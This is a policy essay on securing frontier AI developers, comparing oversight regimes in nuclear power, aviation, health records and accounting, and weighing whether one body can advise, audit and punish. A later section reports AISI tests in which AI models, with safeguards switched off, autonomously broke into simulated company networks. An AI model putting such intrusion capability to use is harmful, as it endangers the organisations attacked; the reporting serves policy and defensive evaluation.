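Five days earlier, Anthropic had announced much deeper access. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that a METR team would get "employee-like access" and publish its risk assessments, and that Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a high-access assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to the assessment, METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of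 the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on the missing material.

The deeper access led to a useful disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A second opinion is especially valuable on this question because a company that judges its own thresholds can also decide when stricter duties begin. An earlier review seems to have affected what Anthropic wrote. In May, METR (2026) issued a second version of its review of the February risk report because it expected Anthropic to revise the report. Neither version of the review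 shows that the company changed a control.

Some critics think the arrangement does more harm than good. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR has too few staff and isn't independent enough. METR itself acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges is right that the comparison with banks fails, since a bank can't remove its supervisors. But METR's October review wasn't lenient, and without it the public would know less about the weakness of Anthropic's monitoring.

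None of this is a security audit. The section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) that METR reviewed in October has less than a page on the security of model weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes a more thorough review, in which outsiders with deep access to private information would check a developer's safety and security claims. Its four levels of assurance range from an audit of limited length to continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A review of one internal document, like METR's, would probably fall short of even the lowest level.

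Without that kind of access, disputes about security can't be resolved. When Anthropic objected to RAND's assessment of its security, nobody outside the company could tell which was right.

### From a million clinics to a dozen developers

HIPAA covers more than a million organisations, many of them small practices without a security specialist. Frontier developers are few and rich, and they have security teams. They will surely do better than the hospitals on ordinary controls, and they can't use Contractor D's excuse about the cost of multifactor login.

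Contractor F, by contrast, had the money for the control but mistakenly decided that something it already had was good enough. A frontier developer makes the same kind of judgement when it limits outgoing data through its network settings and postpones enforcing the limit in hardware. That judgement may be right, but the developer's own managers are poorly placed to know, particularly when the hardware would delay their research.

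Checking a few companies also takes few staff. If a team of 20, like INPO's, spent two weeks a year at each of a dozen developers, the visits would take 480 person-weeks, or about ten people working full-time for a year. Preparation and reports might double that. HHS could never visit a million clinics, but a dozen developers are few enough that a lack of inspectors would be a poor reason not to check them.

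Peer pressure may be harder to transfer to AI developers. When INPO began, most nuclear operators served separate regions and didn't compete for customers, so they lost little by helping or criticising one another. AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers, and a leaked bad grade would help a rival. They are also less certain to suffer from one another's failures. A theft at one company might bring harsh regulation for all of them, or it might just send customers to the others. It might also stay secret for years, whereas the accident at Three Mile Island was widely known within days. AI developers have neither a mutual insurer that reads their grades nor a regulator that can close a data centre for poor security.

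Developers could give themselves a financial stake in keeping their commitments. Mengesha proposes that companies file plans for AI emergencies with a public registry and post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act as promised. Bonds could also cover security. A developer would state which controls it has in place, deposit money, and lose part of the deposit for each control that an assessor found missing.

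In these cases, competent and repeated checking seems to matter more than who wrote the rules or how large the fines are. HIPAA had fines but almost no checks, and most of the organisations audited fell short. The plants that INPO reviews have done well with thorough checks and no fines. Penalties still matter when a company reads its bad results and does nothing, as Peach Bottom did. Mitch and colleagues found that regulators use penalties sparingly and usually give a company time to correct a fault first. Purely voluntary rules look weak on this evidence, but an AI security body wouldn't necessarily have to fine its members often.

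### Data that could settle the question

The White House accord makes it possible to test self-attestation with little effort. Before the new auditors begin, each of the six companies could state which of RAND's recommended controls it has in operation, and the auditors could check a random selection. If a developer claims 100 controls and ten of them are missing, an auditor who checks 30 at random has only about a 2 per cent chance of finding no missing controls. The auditors could then publish the combined error rate for all six companies, without revealing to attackers which company lacks which controls. A rate near zero would be good evidence for the voluntary approach.

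To find out whether the controls stop intruders, a skilled team would have to try to break in, and try again a year later. Improvement wouldn't prove that audits had caused it, because developers might have tightened security anyway. Auditors could get a fairer comparison by checking half of each company's data centres in the first year and all of them in the second. If only the audited half had improved by the second year, most of the improvement would be due to the audits.

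The effect of penalties must be measured separately. Auditors could record how many of the faults they find remain after 90 days, and compare companies that might lose a federal contract over them with companies that face no formal penalty. With six companies, the result would be suggestive at best.

When the law behind the chemical industry's security standards lapsed in 2023, the government lost the power to enforce them, but the facilities and their chemicals remained. If those facilities have kept up their guards, fences and network controls since then, that would be good evidence that rules can outlast their enforcement. But the government also lost the power to require inspections, which would have shown whether they did. It could still ask a random sample of facilities to admit inspectors, though the ones that agreed would probably be those with the least to hide.

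## Should the body that gives help also write the rules and check the result?

Few people are competent to check AI security, and those who know a developer's defences best often helped to build them. An organisation that both gives help and checks the result would save time and staff. Legislators and regulators in other industries have argued for decades, usually after a disaster, about whether one body can do both well.

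### How the four roles conflict

An organisation that wants to close the implementation gap can write rules, help companies carry them out, check the result and punish failures. Suppose an engineer from such an organisation spends six months designing a frontier developer's internal network. The engineer puts the servers that hold the model weights behind one closely watched gateway, but forgets that the backup system has its own connection to the outside. A year later, the developer asks the same engineer to certify the network.

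The engineer now has a reason to go easy, because failing the network would be embarrassing and might lose the organisation a client. A scrupulous engineer could resist that pressure, but even an honest one who overlooked the backup system while designing the network will quite likely overlook it again while inspecting it. An outside inspector might start by asking for a list of every cable that leaves the building, which could reveal the backup system.

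Combining help with punishment causes problems even earlier. If the engineer's organisation could fine the developer, the developer's staff would be slower to admit during the design work that contractors were sharing passwords. And if the organisation later tried to punish the developer for a fault in the network, the developer could reply that it had followed the organisation's advice.

| Roles held together | What the body gains | What can go wrong | Likely seriousness |
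|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and helping | It learns which rules work | It may favour its own methods or products | Mild, unless it sells the help |
| Writing and checking | Its inspectors know what each rule is for | It may blame a company for a fault in the rule | Mild |
| Writing and punishing | Companies take its rules seriously | Nobody independent decides whether a rule was fair | Moderate, less with an outside appeal |
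| Checking and punishing | It can act on what it finds | Companies hide near misses | Moderate |
| Helping and punishing | It can press companies to follow its advice | Companies hide weaknesses from their adviser | Serious |
| Helping and checking | Its inspectors already know the system | It inspects its own work | Serious |

Government agencies often have a fifth role, promoting the industry they regulate or earning money from it. Two of the best-known agency break-ups were about that role, so they are less relevant to security advice than they first appear.

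### Agencies that promoted what they regulated

A 1954 law required the US Atomic Energy Commission to continue making nuclear weapons, encourage a commercial nuclear industry and protect the public from that industry's hazards. Walker and Wellock (2010) conclude in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* that these jobs were in many ways inseparable but proved incompatible inside a single agency. In 1956, for example, the agency granted a construction permit for a new type of reactor on the shore of Lake Erie despite the reservations of its own panel of safety experts.

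A later dispute over waste heat shows the conflict more clearly. Nuclear plants were warming rivers and lakes enough to threaten fish. The agency said it had no legal power over heat, and the courts agreed. But it also opposed bills that would have granted this power without imposing the same conditions on coal and oil plants, because it feared that nuclear power would become less competitive. A body concerned only with safety would have had no reason to consider nuclear power's competitiveness.

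The agency had tried to separate the roles internally. In 1961 it took the regulatory staff out of the general manager's office, and two years later it moved them to a different town. Both sides still answered to the same commissioners. Public trust continued to fall, and by the early 1970s critics were saying that the agency had a conflict of interest.

Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission with the *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, finding that it was in the public interest to separate licensing and regulation from the agency's other work. Safety was one motive, but President Nixon had also asked for a new agency after the 1973 oil embargo, partly in the hope of licensing plants faster. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and regulation in January 1975, and the rest of the old agency later became part of the Energy Department. According to *Atomic Fission*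 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), both successors had to survive attempts to dismantle them.

NRC (2014) credits the split with "ensuring credible oversight", but that is the regulator's opinion of itself. The accident at Three Mile Island happened only four years after the NRC opened, and the presidential commission that investigated it found that the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. The new regulator had inherited much of its staff and many of its habits. The industry later improved, but we can't give the split much of the credit because there are too many other possible causes, including the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

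The Minerals Management Service had a similar mixture of duties. It leased the American seabed to oil companies, collected the revenue and enforced the safety rules. In April 2010 BP's Macondo well blew out, killing 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and releasing more than four million barrels of oil. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling traced the immediate causes to mistakes by BP and two contractors. It also found that mixed duties had confused the agency's goals and left it more open to outside pressure. Under several administrations, the agency had tried to require companies to use a documented system for managing safety risks. It gave way to industry opposition each time and did not adopt the rule until September 2010.

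Interior Secretary Ken Salazar divided the agency into separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue, explaining that its missions conflicted, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011). ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions* reports that the commission's two chairmen thought his first reorganisation didn't go far enough, because the divisions still reported to the same senior official. The commission wanted an independent safety agency within the department.

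The government has now reversed much of this. Stevenson (2026), in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, reports that Salazar's successor Doug Burgum signed an order in July 2026 to reunite the leasing and safety bureaus. The Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* justifies the merger by citing duplicated managers and computer systems. It also attributes the disaster mainly to companies' operational failures rather than to the old agency's structure. This account is selective, because the national commission criticised both. But the department is keeping revenue collection separate, which suggests that it still accepts part of the argument for the split.

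Democratic lawmakers have asked Congress's auditors whether the merger is "collapsing the firewall" around safety, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*. It is hard to tell how much the firewall achieved. The government also tightened its rules on well control and blowout preventers after 2010, so a before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of the split. The merger won't provide a clean test either, because the administration has proposed cutting the two bureaus' staff by 20 per cent at the same time, and those cuts could explain any rise in accidents.

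In *Structured to Fail*, Carrigan (2017) challenges the view that competing missions explain such disasters. The revenue and safety staff at the Minerals Management Service worked largely apart, and before the spill, reformers had wanted them to cooperate more. The agency also had some financial reason to be strict, because part of its budget came from leases that weren't yet producing oil.

Carrigan's statistics nonetheless support separation. According to the Cato Institute's review of the book, Carrigan compared 144 federal agencies using the White House's ratings of 1,062 programmes between 2002 and 2008. Regulators that also had other missions scored 32 per cent lower on average than other regulators. But the government was rating itself, and agencies with several missions may have harder jobs. Carrigan adds in *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* that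 combined missions typically do most harm when they conflict with a programme's own targets. A duty to promote AI exports could easily conflict with security. Advising a developer on guarding model weights has the same aim as inspecting how well it guards them, so the danger of combining those two jobs is that people would be judging their own work.

### Boeing's delegates and Enron's auditors

Aviation and accounting are closer parallels to the engineer's network. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees check whether Boeing's designs comply with FAA rules. They act on the FAA's behalf, but Boeing pays them. The FAA relies on them because it has too few engineers to do all this work itself, and because Boeing's engineers know the aircraft better.

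The software that contributed to both 737 MAX crashes could repeatedly push the plane's nose down because of a reading from a single faulty sensor. In one simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software and judged the result catastrophic. Investigators for the House of Representatives reported in 2020 that several Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this and hadn't told the agency. The investigators also cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of such employees who replied had perceived undue pressure.

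Congress responded in December 2020 by keeping the arrangement but adding safeguards. The FAA must now approve the employees Boeing chooses and assign its own advisers to them, and it can fine managers who interfere with their work. An expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of the system had reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still affect these employees' salaries and their risk of being laid off. The progress is modest, and nobody yet knows whether it has prevented an accident.

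An independent check can also fail. After the crashes, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificate for each new 737 MAX and took over the job. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that should have held it in place. The FAA had issued that aircraft's certificate. Its inspectors had no stake in Boeing's success, but their final check wasn't thorough enough to find bolts missing behind a finished cabin wall. In September 2025, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some of the certificates.

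The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million in 2000 for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other services. It had also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing, so it was partly checking its own work. Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding huge debts in off-the-books partnerships, and many people blamed Andersen's leniency on its consulting fees.

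The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricts the other services an auditor may sell to a company it audits. The auditor may not design the company's financial information systems, keep its books or run its internal audits. A committee of the company's directors, instead of its managers, chooses the auditor and must approve in advance most other services the auditor provides. The law also created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies.

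Research supports inspecting auditors more strongly than it supports the ban on consulting. In a 2004 study of companies that had to correct their accounts between 1995 and 2000, William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz found no consistent link between such corrections and auditors' fees for designing financial systems or doing internal audits. Some countries blocked the new American board from inspecting audit firms on their territory, which allowed Phillip Lamoreaux to compare foreign auditors who faced inspection with those who didn't. Lamoreaux found in 2016 that those open to inspection reported more weaknesses in their clients' controls and more often warned that a client might fail.

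These studies concern accounts, so it's hard to know how far they apply to computer networks. They suggest that someone should repeat a sample of the checks even if mixed roles are banned.

### What companies tell an adviser

Most of the American security regimes that RAND studied don't completely separate advice from checking. Mitch and colleagues found that auditors often act as consultants, helping companies understand how a general requirement applies to them. Regulators supply templates for security plans and then help managers improve their plans. The health department provides interactive tools that small clinics can use to assess their own risks.

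This kind of advice is much more limited than designing a network. An auditor who tells the developer that a rule on outside connections also covers backup systems has explained the rule and can still judge whether the developer complied. An auditor who chooses and configures the equipment would later be inspecting their own work. Mitch and colleagues' finding shows that combining advice with auditing is common and workable. It doesn't show that the combination is harmless, because they didn't measure whether auditors who advise are more lenient.

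Supporters of advisory bodies that have no power to punish argue that companies tell them more. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, for example, writes guidance, advises organisations and helps them after serious attacks, but it can't fine anyone. Regulators for energy, transport and other essential services use the NCSC's assessment framework to check companies, and can fine them up to £17 million.

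A hospital that calls the NCSC during an attack might still fear that the news will reach the Information Commissioner's Office, which can fine it for losing patients' data. Under an agreement the two bodies signed in 2023, the NCSC won't pass on what a victim has told it unless the victim consents, and the commissioner may reduce a fine for a company that has worked with the NCSC.

The NCSC handled 429 incidents in the year to August 2025, so victims do ask it for help. Nobody knows how many would have asked if it could also fine them. Even without that power, it doesn't hear about every attack. In May 2023 the NCSC and the commissioner's office said they were increasingly concerned about attacks that victims never report, particularly those involving ransomware.

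Better evidence comes from American aviation. In 1975 the FAA set up a programme for reporting safety problems, but pilots and air traffic controllers were wary of confiding in the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, took over the reports and began removing names before sharing what it learned. NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. Pilots report partly because the FAA usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation if they do so within ten days. A frontier developer's engineers might also be more willing to describe a near miss to a neutral body, especially if doing so earned the company some leniency.

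### Safeguards and what they cost

Putting helpers and inspectors in separate divisions of one organisation is the cheapest way to keep some of the benefits of both combining and separating them. The inspectors can consult nearby specialists, and the organisation pays for only one set of offices. But the separation also stops useful information from reaching the inspectors, and leaders in charge of both divisions can still favour one, as happened at the Atomic Energy Commission. An AI security body could protect its inspectors by giving them their own budget and letting them report without the director's approval.

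A ban on checking one's own advice addresses the engineer's conflict more directly. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the international standard for certifying management systems, forbids certification companies from consulting on them. It also treats two years as a suitable minimum gap before a former consultant may audit the same client.

Barring specialists from inspecting systems they helped design creates a shortage of experts. Suppose a body employs five specialists in shielding computers against radio leaks, and three of them help a developer design its racks. Only two can then inspect the racks, and if another developer asks for help next month, the body may have to turn it away. The inspectors could still use some of the advisers' expertise if the rule let advisers explain the design to them but not vote on the result.

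Outside auditors who have never advised a developer don't have to judge their own advice, but they cost more and need time to learn how the developer's systems work. A developer that hires its own auditor can also choose a lenient one. After Enron, Congress partly addressed this risk by having company directors, rather than managers, choose the auditor. An AI security body could go further by collecting a fee from every developer and assigning the auditors itself.

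Publishing results lets others see whether an organisation is being lenient with its clients. For example, it could publish the pass rate of developers it has advised, and have an outside team repeat some of those inspections. If its own inspectors passed 95 per cent of the controls and the outside team passed only 70 per cent, the organisation would need to explain the difference. It should publish only totals, and only after the developers have fixed the faults.

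### Which roles each organisation can combine

One body can safely write rules and help companies carry them out, as the SL5 Task Force does, but it shouldn't certify or punish a developer it has advised. It could still write the test procedures and train the assessors, as long as others decide who passes. Outsiders should also lead the attacks on its mock data centre, because the people who built it will tend to test the weaknesses they already thought of. The Task Force would lose little by giving up certification, since it mainly needs developers' engineers to speak frankly about what won't work.

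A public standards institute can write guidance, give advice and run tests if the result is a list of findings for the developer to fix. Britain's AI Security Institute, which says it does not seek to mandate requirements, fits this description. More is at stake when a certificate or government contract depends on the result. The American centre supports testing for federal purchasing, so the staff who help a developer improve its model's defences shouldn't also run the test that decides whether agencies may buy the model.

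The American centre also has a promotional role, because its mission includes guarding against burdensome foreign regulation. If Congress turned it into a regulator, as in RAND's strictest option, it would look rather like the Atomic Energy Commission. Congress could avoid this by giving the new regulator's board real independence and leaving the defence of American companies abroad to another part of the Commerce Department.

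Industry practice groups can write guidance and help their members follow it. Members could also learn a good deal from reviewing one another, as nuclear operators do. But reviewers have a reason to be lenient, because they know their own companies will be reviewed in turn. Such reviews are therefore more useful as private advice than as proof to the public, unless a regulator also oversees the companies, as the NRC oversees nuclear plants.

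A body that certifies or compels can write rules, check compliance and impose penalties, provided that companies can appeal to someone outside it. It can also explain its rules and publish examples of good practice. It should leave the design and installation of controls to others, even though this is inconvenient for small developers that need help. Those developers could turn to a separate adviser under an agreement like the NCSC's, which would let them ask for help during a break-in without immediately risking a fine.

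The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would need a further safeguard, because its founders would set the standards and certify their own auditors. A majority of independent directors could control the list of auditors and assign one to each company. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would still have plenty of influence over the technical standards, where their engineers' knowledge is most useful.

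## Can these organisations keep pace with AI?

An independent inspector with an outdated checklist can approve a network that an attacker using current methods could take over within a day. Supporters of industry bodies and supporters of public bodies each claim that theirs would keep the checklist up to date.

Supporters of industry bodies argue that these bodies have well-paid engineers and can move quickly because they aren't bound by formal procedure. Supporters of public bodies reply that fast advice is of little use if companies agree only on what suits them, and that government staff have access to secret intelligence and no product to launch. Mitch and colleagues found examples that support both sides, including federal rules that became outdated and industry rules that were incomplete.

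### What attackers gained in 2026

AISI measures how quickly the threat is changing by testing whether AI models can break into simulated company networks, called "cyber ranges", without human help. One range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average.

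Mythos Preview failed a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes the kind of computers that run industrial machinery. It got stuck in the office part of the network. A newer version finished Cooling Tower in May.

Both networks were small and had no defenders, and AISI had planted weaknesses in them. AISI therefore built Zero Energy, a harder range that imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and special workstations for administrators. As AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains, AISI did not plant a way in, so a model had to find its own. AISI published the results on 1 December.

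| Reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | First to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts |
| May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | First to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Finished in all 11 completed attempts |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Finished in all 12 attempts |

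An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt at Zero Energy (AISI, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*). GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). For comparison, the SL5 standard is designed for an attacker with a budget of up to $1 billion.

The result has important limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a Windows feature that protects stored passwords was also off. A mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. No security team was watching the network, whereas a frontier developer's security staff might have noticed the intrusion within an hour. However, AISI gave the models no human help, and Zorz notes that a person steering the model or a bigger budget could have improved the results.

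Criminals can't easily get GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards, but they can download open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, and remove the safeguards. In the summer of 2026 AISI found that the best open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. GPT-6 Astra was in use by September, so if the gap stays the same, an open-weight model could match it between January and April 2027. This estimate is only a rough guide, because AISI warned that its finding can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat the more recent jumps in ability.

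Real attacks have changed less than the tests. In early November, the head of Britain's NCSC warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents, though experts hadn't yet seen attackers exploit more flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, but said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

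Much of the old advice is still good. Multifactor login and narrow permissions work against an AI attacker for the same reasons they work against a human one. The parts of a rule most likely to go out of date are its numbers, such as how many days a company may wait before fixing a flaw, and its assumptions about who can carry out which attack. RAND's Security Levels depend on such assumptions, which date from 2024 or earlier. If a criminal gang can now buy skills that only a state had then, some measures on the SL4 list belong at SL3. RAND should ask its experts to score the attack routes again.

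Even AISI, which measures the threat, has trouble predicting it. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking task a model could reliably complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that pace too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*, recounts that experts spent five months building the Zero Energy test and that the models solved it the first time AISI tested them. AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

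### How long a rule takes to change

Less than eight months passed between an AI first defeating AISI's weakly defended network and the results from its hardened one. Few organisations in this field have changed a binding rule that quickly.

| Change | Who made it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| First draft of incident-reporting guidelines, 2026 | Open Secure AI Alliance | About a week |
| Tighter controls on its own hacking tests, 2026 | AISI | Two months or less |
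| New guidance on software updates in the catalogue of controls, 2025 | NIST, on the president's orders | Under three months |
| Emergency security orders to nuclear plants after 11 September 2001 | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Five months |
| Agreement to share information about threats, 2025 | Frontier Model Forum | 20 months |
| Payment card standard, from version 3.2.1 to 4.0 | Card companies' council | Nearly four years |
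| Permanent security rule to follow the emergency nuclear orders | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Seven and a half years |

These changes differ too much in size for the table to be used to rank the organisations, but it suggests that public or private ownership matters less than both sides claim. The card companies' council, an industry body, took almost four years to write a new version of its standard, then gave merchants three more years to meet some of the requirements. NIST, a government agency, added to its catalogue within a summer. Full revisions of binding standards were slow whoever wrote them, while the quick changes were drafts, small additions, changes to an organisation's own practice, or orders under powers that a regulator already had.

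Some of the delay serves a purpose. An American regulator that changes a binding rule normally has to publish a draft, take comments and give reasons for the final version. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology on OpenAI's blueprint of the same name, argues that public consultation helps to prevent capture by the industry. A body that can rewrite its rules at any time is always open to pressure from the most technically capable company it deals with. Predictable rules also let companies plan. A developer that has just ordered equipment to satisfy a rule would have good reason to object if the rule changed before delivery.

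But consultation can drag on for years over a single definition. Congress passed a law in 2022 that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks. Four years later, Khan notes, the government still hadn't settled which incidents count.

### Where other industries fell behind

Some of the oldest rules are still in place more because of neglect than because of procedure. The US government issued guidance for high-risk chemical plants in 2009, and the Department of Homeland Security could have revised it without an act of Congress. But an independent review in 2020 found that the department hadn't reviewed or updated the cybersecurity part in more than a decade. Some plants told the reviewers that the standards no longer applied to the systems they used.

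FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for federal agencies, had a different problem. It received more applications than it could process, and approvals came so late that some agencies used services without them. Those agencies got no protection from the standard, however good it may have been. An AI security body could cause the same problem if a developer needed its approval to open a data centre, because the developer might run the model in an older, less secure building while it waited.

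The Office for Civil Rights, which enforces the rules on American health records, had too few people. Between 2010 and 2023 its investigative staff fell by 30 per cent while incidents and complaints rose substantially, according to Mitch and colleagues. At one point it had 60 investigators for more than a million organisations, or about one for every 17,000.

The electricity industry's experience suggests that expertise alone isn't enough to keep security rules up to date. The industry drafted its own rules, yet a 2019 government review found that they didn't fully cover the practices in NIST's cybersecurity framework, which had been public for five years. Federal regulators share the blame because they had approved the rules.

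In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, to write the technical standards for the AI Act by the end of April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Their committees rely on experts from companies, universities and national standards bodies, and most drafts need the agreement of many countries. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed to skip a formal vote on some of the late drafts. A month later the Commission proposed delaying the main rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027.

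Those standards cover uses of AI such as screening job applicants, so the delay did little direct harm to the security of model weights. For the most capable general-purpose models, the Commission relied on a code of practice, which independent experts drafted in about nine months. The code came out in July 2025, ten weeks late but before the developers' duties began. This is decent evidence that a small group of drafters can work faster than a standards committee, though the code doesn't create the same legal presumption as a harmonised standard.

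### Staff, money and deadlines

The British institute has grown quickly and had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024. The British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) describes the institute's testing team as the biggest at any government-backed AI body. The government put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became the institute in 2023. In 2024 the US Congress allowed up to $10 million for the AI Safety Institute, as NIST's AI centre was then called. If good AI engineers cost $1 million a year, as Thomas estimates, the full $10 million would have paid for only ten of them for a year. The US institute could also borrow staff from the rest of NIST, so its real position was somewhat better.

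FINRA's members pay for its $1.3 billion budget, and an AI body with the power to charge fees could easily raise more than Congress gave NIST's institute. Most industry practice groups don't have that power, and the Frontier Model Forum's $10 million for research is spread over several years and many projects. The companies therefore hold most of the industry's financial advantage, and a practice group benefits only when they lend it their engineers.

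Staff shortages matter most when a rule gives the reviewer a deadline. OpenAI's blueprint would let a developer go ahead if the government's evaluators ran out of time. Khan points out that the requirement is therefore only as effective as the agency's ability to finish evaluations on time.

Suppose the deadline is 30 days, and five developers each release a substantially new model every two months. The agency would have 30 reviews a year, with two or three under way at any time. If each review needs ten people, a staff of 25 is enough on average. But developers tend to release models in response to one another's launches. If all five released a model in the same month, the agency would need 50 people, and with only 25, half the reviews would be unfinished at the deadline. A developer could also deliberately release a model in a busy month.

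Congress could let the agency extend the deadline when several models arrive together. That would protect the review, but it would also give the agency less reason to hire enough people, and developers would have to wait longer. A better rule might allow one short extension and require the agency to publish how often it uses the extension.

### One requirement, written two ways

An organisation can also reduce the number of times it has to revise a rule by stating the result it wants instead of the method. A rule about security updates for the servers that hold model weights could take either form:

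- **Prescriptive:** "Install every critical security update within 14 days of its release."
- **Outcome-based:** "An attacker using the best publicly available tools must be unable to take control of a server that holds model weights."

Fourteen days is a realistic limit for installing updates that fix serious flaws, because Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme sets the same one. An auditor can check this prescriptive rule with a list of updates and their installation dates, without knowing how an attack works, and two auditors will almost always reach the same answer. One security manager told Mitch and colleagues that the prescriptive rules for secret government work were easier to follow because they were unambiguous.

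A fixed 14-day limit for installing security updates gave decent protection when attackers needed weeks to turn a published flaw into a working attack. If an AI model can do it overnight, a company may be exposed for 13 days and still pass its audit. Its managers might refuse to pay for faster updates because the company already complies. Mitch and colleagues heard a similar complaint from a security expert, who thought that companies under rigid rules tend to tick boxes and assume they are safe.

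The outcome-based rule automatically gets stricter as the public tools improve, and it also covers flaws for which no update exists. But checking compliance requires a skilled team with current AI models to spend perhaps two weeks trying to break in. Someone then has to judge whether a failed attack means the server is secure or the team wasn't good enough, and the people who can make this judgement are the hardest to hire. Two experts could disagree in good faith, and the developer's lawyers would quote the one whose view was more favourable.

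Outcome-based rules also take work to keep current. The chemical plants had 18 such standards, but the guidance explaining them went out of date. A plant manager who reads "secure your computer systems" still needs up-to-date guidance on what that requires.

Most of the industries that Mitch and colleagues studied mix the two forms. The payment card standard specifies methods but lets a company use others if it can show that the result is the same. The European code of practice takes a similar approach to AI. Developers who follow it state which attackers they intend to stop, then use either the measures it lists or alternatives that meet the same objectives.

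For model weights, it is probably best to state the required result in the law or contract and put the numbers in a separate list that expires every six months. If the organisation failed to renew the 14-day limit in time, meeting it would no longer count as proof of compliance, and developers would have to pass a break-in test instead. Developers would therefore have a strong reason to press the organisation to keep the list current. Requirements for buildings and chips need longer terms because these take years to prepare.

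### Five companies and their supervisors

Keeping pace may be manageable because the United States has only about five frontier developers, by Khan's count. Khan argues that at this scale, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new private auditing industry. A regulator could post eight specialists at each company. Even at $1 million each, these 40 people would cost $40 million a year, a tiny fraction of what the companies spend on computing.

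Close supervision also lets a regulator act before it has rewritten the general rule. If resident inspectors learned that a new model could defeat a certain kind of gateway, they could find out within days which of the five companies used that kind. A regulator with the right powers could then order those companies to disconnect their gateways. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission did much the same on a larger scale after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It ordered every operating plant to strengthen its security, and finished the permanent rule years later.

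This is a good answer to the worry about slow rules, but it has drawbacks. Orders given in private are harder for outsiders to judge, and inspectors who spend years inside one company may start to see things as its managers do. Any of the five companies could also hire away half the team. Rotating inspectors between companies and making them wait before taking a job at one would help, although both would make recruitment harder.

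Supervisors of five American companies would also have no control over the attackers' tools. Even if they kept GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards under review, they could face an equally skilled open-weight model from a foreign developer a few months later. They would have to treat every new model, including the companies' own, as a possible weapon against the companies they supervise.

### Signs that an organisation is keeping up

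A good way to measure an organisation's pace would be to record when someone demonstrated a new kind of attack, when the organisation changed a requirement in response, and when its member companies had the new control working. The last date matters most, and an organisation that changed its requirements quickly would still do badly on it if its members were slow to implement them. The number of documents published is a poor measure, since a practice group can produce a new guide every month without changing any requirement.

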